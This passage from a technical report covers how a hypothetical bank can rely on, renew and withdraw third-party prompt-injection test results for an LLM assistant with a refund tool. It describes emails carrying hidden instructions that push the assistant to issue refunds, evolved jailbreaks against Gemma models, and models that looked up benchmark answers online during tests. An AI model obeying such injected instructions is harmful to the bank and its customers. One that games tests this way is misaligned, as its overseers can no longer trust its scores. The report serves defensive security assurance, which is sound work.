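| Supervision | A certification body can demand a new assessment | Usually nobody can |
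| Passing on details | Standard report for the next evaluator | The provider and tester decide |
| Time limit | 18 months at most | None in common use |

The 18-month limit would be far too long for a model that is updated under the same name. At the rate OpenAI has been updating chat-latest, it would go through about nine to thirteen versions in that time. Using a fixed snapshot avoids this problem, but new attack methods could still make the test results outdated. Smart card evaluators at least have shared documents that help them recognise when attack methods have changed greatly.

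Some of the smart card rules would still work well for the bank. It can require a precisely described configuration, set an expiry date, let its own tester see the original attacks in confidence, and test the combined product. No certification body will enforce these rules, so the bank has to put them into contracts.

### Schemes designed for AI

The AI Controls Matrix, published by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, is a catalogue of 247 security objectives for companies that make or use AI. Version 1.1 has 13 objectives on model security (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). A company can publish its own answers to a questionnaire of 320 questions or get certified by an outside auditor. The matrix divides responsibilities among five roles, and the bank is an application provider because it builds an end-user application on someone else's model (Cloud Security Alliance, *AI Controls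 Matrix*).

Auditors have separate instructions for each role. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells them to confirm that a sample of models went through adversarial testing before release. They should also check that the provider records what changed since the previous version, fixes the weaknesses testers find, and retests the model. These checks are sensible, and a customer could hardly carry them out from outside. But they set no maximum attack success rate, so a provider could pass them with a model that still follows instructions in some hostile emails.

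Guidance for customers limits how much they can rely on an audit of their provider. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits. They also check whether the customer tests for prompt injection, reviews new model versions and can return to an earlier one. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advises customers to check the provider's audit report for gaps that matter to their own use. For the bank, a report that never mentions tools would have an obvious gap.

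HITRUST, a certification body for information security, has the most direct rules on inheritance. Its AI security certification has up to 44 requirements. A developer can inherit an AI supplier's validated results in full for four of them and in part for another 21. For example, control over access to the model can be fully inheritable, but logging is only partly inheritable because the supplier and the developer each log their own part of the system. The supplier must take part in HITRUST's inheritance programme, and its assessment must include the requirement and be open to inheritance. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the wider security assessment it accompanies.

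Attack testing is among the 19 requirements that a developer can't inherit. HITRUST treats it as a dual responsibility, so the supplier and the developer must each do it. To earn the certificate, the bank would have to test its assistant before deploying a new model, before moving to a new AI platform, and at least once a year. The bank could not substitute the tester's result of 0 in 520 for its own test, even under a scheme built around inheritance. The rule is reasonable, given how much a system prompt or a refund tool can change the outcome of an attack.

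### Company certificates and model test results

These AI certificates mainly cover how a company works, whereas an attack success rate measures how often attacks on a model succeeded. A provider with excellent access controls, complete records and regular attack tests can still release a model that hidden instructions easily mislead, while an uncertified provider's model may resist attacks well. HITRUST also allows some deficiencies, so a certified company may not have fully met every requirement.

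A company certificate can still help the bank judge whether the host continues to run the tested model, which the bank can't tell from its test result. Suppose a provider listed the rule "nobody changes the weights behind a snapshot name" as one of its controls. A SOC 2 auditor could inspect the change records and access rights for a whole year, while the bank can only compare samples of answers. The auditor's opinion would still be about the past, and OneTrust's auditor warns that controls may become inadequate as conditions change. But the opinion and the tester's signed record together would give the bank better evidence than either alone.

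When a supplier shows a certificate, the bank should ask which controls the auditor tested, over what period, and whether those controls cover the release and replacement of models, because "SOC 2 certified" on a sales page doesn't include any of these details.

### What EU law requires model providers to share

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Article 53 requires providers to prepare one set of documents for the authorities, who can request it, and another for developers who want to build the model into their own systems. Annexes XI and XII, respectively, list the minimum contents of each set.

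| Information | For downstream developers (Annex XII) | For authorities (Annex XI) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable use | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of integration | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Type, origin and preparation | The same, in more detail |
| Evaluation methods and results | Not listed | Yes, in detail for models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing | Not listed | Yes, for models with systemic risk |

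Security test results are therefore not on the minimum list for developers. A model with systemic risk is, roughly, one powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that Chae and colleagues also cite. For such a model, the authorities can ask the provider for its evaluation results and a description of its attack testing. The bank has no such right.

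The bank can still argue from the wording of Article 53, under which the documents for developers must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. If a provider knows that its model often obeys instructions hidden in emails, that is surely a limitation. The provider can reply that Annex XII leaves test results out and that the Act protects trade secrets. On balance, the article supports a request for a summary of known weaknesses much better than a request for the full test record.

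The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, strengthens such a request. Signatories promise to give developers further information, normally within 14 days and subject to confidentiality, if they need it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. A narrow question is more likely to succeed than a general demand for "all security tests". For example, the bank could ask how often the snapshot obeyed injected instructions in the provider's own tests, and which filters those tests used.

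The Act does not require either set of documents for models under free and open-source licences, unless they have systemic risk. A bank that switched to such a model so that it could verify the weights might therefore lose its legal claim to documentation. The bank also could not treat a model's popularity as a sign of good documentation, since Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between how often people download a model and how much its documentation covers governance.

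### When evidence about a similar model counts

The Code has a rule for reusing evidence between models, but it serves a different purpose from the bank's. A provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular systemic risk. The reference model has normally passed a full risk assessment, and the provider must know enough about its design, behaviour and safeguards. The provider must then show three things about the new model:

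1. It creates no materially different way for the harm to occur.
2. It scores no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences.
3. It has no other known difference that could be expected to increase the risk.

If these conditions hold, the provider can do less new work, and in particular doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk.

The systemic risks in the Code include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. A model with a lower capability score usually poses less danger of these kinds, but it may be easier to fool with a hostile email, which is the bank's concern. A provider could correctly classify the successor to P-large-2026-06-10 as similarly safe under the Code even if the successor obeyed some of the 520 emails that its predecessor resisted. The bank should not rely on this classification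 to extend the old test result to the new snapshot.

### What the bank must show itself

Under the AI Act, the bank is the provider of its assistant if it develops the assistant and puts it into service under its own name. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that answers emails and issues refunds probably isn't high-risk, but the bank must still make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

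If the bank let the assistant help decide who gets a loan, the law would require a risk management system, tests of the complete system, and suitable protection against attempts to manipulate it. The technical file would have to contain test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The independent tester's record could go into this file as evidence about one component, but it could not replace evidence about the loan assistant, because the legal duty applies to the system the bank puts into use.

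For high-risk systems, the Act also requires the system's provider and its component suppliers to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This requirement gives the developer of a loan assistant a stronger basis than Annex XII for demanding test records.

Certification under a private scheme doesn't settle these questions. Bregkou reports that 50 of the matrix's 247 objectives have a full match in the AI Act, 112 a partial one and 85 none. Because this comparison starts from the matrix's objectives, it doesn't show how much of the Act a company fulfils by following them.

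### Contract terms for the bank

The bank has a contract with cloud host C, and perhaps one with the model provider, but none with the tester, whom the provider paid. If the report turned out to be careless, the bank might have no claim against anyone. It should ask for four things:

| Term | Who has to agree | What the bank should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tester | Snapshot, host, region and tested configuration, with the digest of the signed record |
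| Right to rely | Tester | The bank as a named user, permission to show the record to auditors and supervisors, and a stated limit on liability |
| Notice of changes | Provider and host | Warning before changes to weights, filters, routing or serving software that could affect security |
| Access to the record | Tester and provider | The full record, and the attack prompts for the bank's own tester in confidence |

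**Scope.** A supplier's promise that its model "has passed independent security testing" gives the buyer almost no assurance, because the test could have covered any version of the model and any attack. The contract should identify the test record by its digest and state what the test left out, which in the bank's case includes refunds.

Readers of audit reports often have fewer rights to rely on or share them than they assume. OneTrust's report is for customers and others with sufficient knowledge of the service. Anyone else "may not rely" on it, and the auditor accepts no duties towards them. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page offers OpenAI's audit report to Salesforce customers, who may use it only to decide whether to use OpenAI's services. They may share it only with their own employees and those of their affiliates, unless OpenAI consents or the law compels disclosure. A bank that accepted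 these terms could not simply give the report to an outside auditor. Salesforce attaches similar terms to Microsoft's report on its Azure OpenAI service.

The bank could ask the tester to sign a short letter with wording such as this:

> The Bank may rely on test record b7e2... when deciding whether and how to use P-large-2026-06-10. It may show the record in confidence to its auditors, its supervisors and testers working for it.

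The tester will probably want to cap its liability, or charge for the letter, because it can't control what the bank builds. That is fair as long as the cap is clear. If the tester accepts no responsibility, the bank can still use the report as information, but it should repeat the most important attacks itself.

**Notice of changes.** The clause should cover filters and serving software as well as new model versions. Because a new test takes at least a week, 30 days' notice is reasonable to request. A provider can't wait 30 days to block a dangerous attack, so it should be free to make urgent fixes at once, as long as it tells the bank the same day. The clause should also let the bank stay on the old snapshot until the new test is finished, if the host can still offer it. The tester should promise to report errors it discovers later.

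**Access to the record.** A summary may be enough for the bank to choose a model, but not to defend that choice after an incident, so the bank should be able to download the full signed record and keep it for as long as customers could bring claims. The bank can follow the smart card rule for the attack prompts and have the tester pass them to the bank's own tester, so that the bank's staff never see them.

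A bank may have enough bargaining power to obtain these terms. Banks in the EU can also point to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. A small developer that buys API access with a credit card will usually have to accept the standard terms, but it can compare what providers publish before choosing one and prefer a model with a public, signed test record that anyone may use.

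## Renewing and withdrawing inherited results

The result of 0 in 520 describes a service as it ran from 7 to 9 September 2026. Good contracts require the provider and the host to warn the hypothetical bank of changes. But people with no obligation to the bank can also do things that invalidate a result, and so can the bank itself.

### Events that end or weaken a result

| Event | Who learns of it first | How the bank can find out | Effect on the result |
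|---|---|---|---|
| New snapshot | Model provider | Changelog, email, the provider's list of models | Ends it once the bank switches |
| Forced upgrade | Provider or host | Retirement notice, daily query of the deployed version | Ends it on the day of the switch |
| Changed filter | Provider or host | Changelog, status page, notice under the contract | Weakens it until someone repeats the attacks |
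| Newly published attack | The attacker or researcher who found it | Security news, flaw reports, the tester | Weakens it, or ends it if the attack works on the assistant |
| Error in the harness | The tester, or another of its customers | Notice from the tester, a withdrawn record | Depends on which runs the error touched |
| Changed application | The bank's own developers | Comparison with the tested configuration before each release | Ends it for the harms that the change affects |

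Forced upgrades are the easiest to plan for. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments at least 60 days before it retires a publicly released model. On 19 February 2026, it told developers that Claude Haiku 3 would retire 60 days later, on 20 April. Customers can export their usage by API key and model to help find forgotten applications that still use an old snapshot. A bank that buys access through a cloud host should ask who will receive the email.

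A changed filter is harder to notice. On 11 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) noted in the changelog of its system card for Claude Fable 5 that it had changed how one set of safeguards behaved. Those safeguards concerned AI development and hardly matter to a bank, but a developer who had read the card only at the model's release would have missed the change.

A newly published attack doesn't change the service, so comparing the model's answers with saved ones won't reveal it. The bank's staff have to read about the attack and try it on the assistant.

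The bank can catch its own changes most reliably. Its release software can compare digests of the system prompt, tool definitions and filter settings with those from the last test and, if any differ, hold the release until someone decides whether the difference matters.

### Why a new version needs its own test

A newer model can be easier to attack than the one it replaces. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including against prompt injection. Heloir Yan (2026) quotes success rates, for attackers with 100 attempts, of 9.6% against Opus 4.8 and 6.0% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic's safeguards closed the gap in practice, but according to Heloir Yan, developers who call the model through the API don't get the relevant ones by default. In July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called the next model, Opus 5, the company's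 least prompt-injectable yet (quoted in Willison, 2026). A bank that adopted each release would have seen security fall and then rise within about two months.

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, compared four generations of Google's openly available Gemma models. An automated attacker evolved jailbreaks by altering and recombining earlier ones, and kept the best attack for each combination of strategy, text encoding and kind of harm. A language model judged the answers. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in the final collection that produced a harmful answer. Mitra ran the process three times on each model, with a different seed for the attacker's random choices each time. Mitra also sent each model 400 standard harmful requests without evolving them.

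| Model | Success rate of evolved attacks (mean ± standard deviation) | Success rate of the standard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 7 billion parameters | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 12.3% ± 4.2 | 4.6% |

A developer who applied Gemma 2's result to Gemma 3 would have underestimated the success rate by 14.7 percentage points. Every run on Gemma 3 gave a higher rate (32.9% to 35.2%) than any run on Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%) or Gemma 4 (7.5% to 14.8%).

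Even so, three seeds per model are too few to show a statistically significant difference between any two models. Mitra used a permutation test, which calculates how often a random division of the six results into two groups of three would separate them as completely as the observed division. Two of the 20 possible divisions, the observed one and its mirror image, are this extreme, so the lowest possible *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Four seeds per model would lower the minimum to 2/70, or about 0.03, but Mitra says a formal test needs five or more.

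The study therefore doesn't prove that Gemma 3 was less robust than Gemma 2. But a developer who carries an old result forward assumes that the new version is at least as robust, and these figures don't support that assumption. They have other limits too. Mitra tested jailbreaks, not instructions hidden in emails, and can't say why Gemma 3 did worse, since Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images but its training may also have differed in other ways. A larger model checked 46 answers that the judge had labelled harmful and agreed on 34.

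An overall improvement can also hide a remaining weakness. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the success rate for cybercrime requests fell from 83.3% to 1.9%, but misinformation requests still succeeded 52.8% of the time. A developer worried about misinformation would have gained much less from the upgrade than the overall rate suggests.

Mitra found that attacks evolved against the other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, compared with 33.7% for attacks evolved against Gemma 3. If the bank's tester sent only the 520 old emails to the next snapshot, another clean result might show little about attacks written for that snapshot. The tester should repeat the old emails to see whether known attacks have started to work, and add new ones developed against the new version.

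### How many attempts a retest needs

Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against the current snapshot and 3% against its successor. At the higher rate, a thousand hostile emails would produce about 30 successes instead of 10. The bank wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (the power of the test), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally secure. The standard formula for the number of independent attempts on each version is:

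```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
  = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004
  ≈ 764
```

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 768, so the tester needs about 770 attempts per version, or 1,540 in all. The number depends heavily on how small a rise the bank wants to detect:

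| Rise in the success rate | Attempts needed on each version |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| From 1% to 3% | About 770 |
| From 1% to 5% | About 280 |
| From 1% to 10% | About 100 |

A check with 100 attempts per version would therefore usually miss a threefold rise. The tester would expect one success against the old version and three against the new one. In about 22% of such checks, the new version would show no more successes than the old one. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for counts this small, would find a significant difference only about 3% of the time, because it requires a result as uneven as 0 against 6. A small check is still worth running after a filter change, when the bank mainly wants to know whether a defence has stopped working altogether.

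If the emails were independent, repeating all 520 would give a power of about 64%. If they came in families with the design effect of 3.4 from the earlier example, the tester would need about 2,600 prompts per version instead of 770. Sending the same prompts to both versions usually reduces the number of attempts needed, because the tester can compare outcomes prompt by prompt.

The tester should attack both versions with the same harness and scoring rule, so it has to finish before the provider retires the old snapshot. With 60 days' notice, a bank that starts in the first week has time for a week of testing and several weeks to deal with the findings. If it waits until the last week, it can only compare the new version's result with one from an earlier test.

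The bank can act without waiting for a significant difference. If even one email in 770 reliably gets the new snapshot to call the refund tool, the bank should fix the problem before switching.

### When the tester finds its own mistake

A fault in a harness can affect many results at once, because a tester uses the same software for several customers. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that test environments built by the security company Irregular had been connected to the internet, although both companies had believed they were closed. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and notified Irregular on 27 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that the same kind of fault had affected tests of OpenAI's models (OpenAI, 2026).

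Anthropic published its account of the fault on 30 July and OpenAI on 4 August. A week after Anthropic's disclosure, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google confirmed only in September that the fault had affected it too, although Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Anyone who relied on a test of a Google model could therefore have learned of the fault about seven weeks later than someone who relied on a test of Claude.

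Anthropic had difficulty finding the affected runs even though it had kept its logs. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which needed a second look.

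The companies also describe the extent of the fault differently. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the issue its customers disclosed came from a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic found incidents in three. A customer who read only Irregular's account might have checked too few results.

Irregular says that incidents, meaning runs in which something went wrong outside the test, occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The number of runs with an open connection matters more to someone relying on a test score, because internet access can change a score without causing an incident. NIST reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking one website lowered their performance by about 15%. Irregular's tests measured hacking ability, so the fault doesn't directly affect a figure like the bank's,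 but a bank's tester could make a similar mistake.

A commentary in SC Media proposes that testers keep a dated record of every run, listing the version of the test environment, the targets, the safeguards and the actual network access. The harness has to try the connection at the start of each run and log the result, because a record of the intended setting would have labelled every faulty run in this case "no internet access". Irregular plans to document its test setups more clearly and to review each evaluation before every run.

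The commentary also proposes two contract terms. The tester would have to report a serious fault in any environment that the customer's test used, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. The customer could also ask the tester to check its past runs against the fault. The invented bank isn't the tester's customer, so it needs the same promises in the letter that lets it rely on the record.

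Suppose the bank's tester finds in November that its harness never delivered some of the 520 emails. If the tester can tell from the logs that 140 were lost, the other 380 attempts still count, and the upper bound on the success rate rises from 0.57% to about 0.79%. If it can't tell which emails arrived, it has to withdraw the whole result.

### Expiry, replacement and revocation

The signature on the faulty record would remain valid, because the lost emails change neither the tester's key nor the signed bytes. The tester could cancel its key, but that would also cast doubt on all its accurate records. With the short-lived certificates described earlier, there is no key left to cancel. The tester therefore has to publish a separate notice about the faulty record, and the bank's software has to check for it.

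**Expiry.** The tester can put an end date in the record, after which the bank's software rejects the record. This works even if the tester has gone out of business or nobody thinks to tell the bank, but it doesn't help with a fault that is discovered before the end date. No formula gives the right period, but six months is reasonable for a fixed snapshot, given how quickly attackers develop new methods. The bank's result would then expire on 9 March 2027, or earlier if the snapshot is retired.

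**Replacement.** A corrected record can supersede an old one by including the old one's digest. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected a web search test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 after better detection of cheating found nine more invalid answers. Because it had kept the individual answers, it could mark these wrong without rerunning the test, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. Mitra's study also corrects an earlier version, which counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack and so gave rates two to three times as high. The earlier version also reported *p*-values of about 0.03 that came from a programming error. Anyone still using it would have the wrong rates and a false claim of significance.

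**Revocation.** If nothing can replace the result yet, or if users need to know why it changed, the tester can sign a statement about the record itself. For the lost emails it might look like this, with an invented type and shortened digests:

```json
{
  "_type": "Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "test-record.json",
      "digest": { "sha256": "b7e2..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "test-status/v0.1",
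  "predicate": {
    "status": "withdrawn",
    "date": "2026-11-20",
    "reason": "Harness did not deliver 140 of 520 emails",
    "replacedBy": { "sha256": "e91c..." }
  }
}
```

The bank's software should accept such a statement only from the tester that signed the original. Otherwise, a provider could withdraw an unfavourable result, or a competitor could withdraw a favourable one.

If the software finds no revocation, either none exists or somebody has blocked or deleted it. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, have long handled this by publishing signed and dated lists of the certificates they have revoked. The bank's tester could sign a list of its withdrawn records every week, even when nothing has changed. If the newest list were more than a week old, the bank's software would treat the result as unconfirmed and alert the staff.

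### Getting flaw reports to every application

Revocation works only if the tester hears about the problem. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel say that researchers often report a flaw to only one AI developer even when it affects others, or don't report it at all. They propose a standard report that gives the system, the time, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. For harmful outputs, the report should also say how often they occur. A coordination centre would receive these reports and pass them to everyone affected along the supply chain.

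Such a centre would struggle to reach developers like the bank, because, as Longpre and Appel acknowledge, it is difficult to catalogue all the products that contain a given model. Signed test records could close part of this gap:

1. A researcher reports a flaw in a snapshot, a filter or a harness to the centre.
2. The centre informs the providers, hosts and testers concerned.
3. Each tester searches its records for the affected snapshot, filter or harness version and publishes a new status for every result that the flaw touches.
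4. Applications that rely on those results find the new status at their next check. The tester also emails the users named in its reliance letters.
5. A company that has approved the result for several applications, as in the example of the bank's nine customer service applications, withdraws its own approval too.

Applications look up the status themselves, so the centre doesn't need to know which ones exist. But a change in status wouldn't reach applications that never check, or those whose developers copied a score from a web page.

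Early warnings can also help attackers. Longpre and Appel note that disclosing a flaw before it is fixed is riskier when other systems share it. The tester could first mark the result as "suspended" without describing the attack, then publish the details once providers have had time to respond. Developers who see the suspension can switch off the most dangerous tools even if they don't know the reason for it.

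Flaws don't carry over to every system, however. Longpre and Appel say that flaws often transfer between similar models, but Mitra found that few evolved attacks worked on another generation of the same model family. If a flaw is reported in a different model, the bank should therefore run a quick test on its own assistant rather than automatically withdraw the inherited results.

### A maintenance schedule for the bank

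The bank needs a safe way to operate without a valid result. Its simplest option is to switch off the refund tool and have staff pay refunds until a new test is finished.

| When | Task | Who | If there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | Log the model name returned with the answer | Software | Alert staff if it differs from the test record |
| Every day | Check the record's status, expiry date and the age of the tester's list | Software | Switch off refunds if the tester has withdrawn or suspended the result |
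| Every day | Query the deployed version and its retirement date | Software | Switch off refunds if the version has changed |
| Every week | Read the changelogs and status pages of the provider and host, and news of attacks | Security staff | Try relevant new attacks on a test copy of the assistant |
| Every month | Compare the model's answers with those saved during the test, and send 100 known attacks | Security staff | Ask the host what has changed, and investigate every success |
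| Before each release | Compare the prompt, tools, filters and permissions with the last tested configuration | Developers | Repeat the tests for every harm that the change affects |
| After notice of a filter change | Send the known attacks again | Security staff | Order a new test if any of them works |
| Within a week of a retirement notice | Book a test of the old and new snapshots, with at least 770 independent attempts on each and some new attacks | Security staff and tester | Stay on the old snapshot while it lasts, then run without refunds |
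| After a fault at the tester | Ask which runs the fault touched, and recalculate the upper bound from the rest | Security staff and tester | Stop relying on the result if the tester can't say |
| By early February 2027 | Order a renewal of the result that expires on 9 March | Security staff | Switch off refunds on 9 March if there is no new record |
| Every six months | Practise running the assistant without refunds | Developers and support staff | Fix the fallback before the next release |
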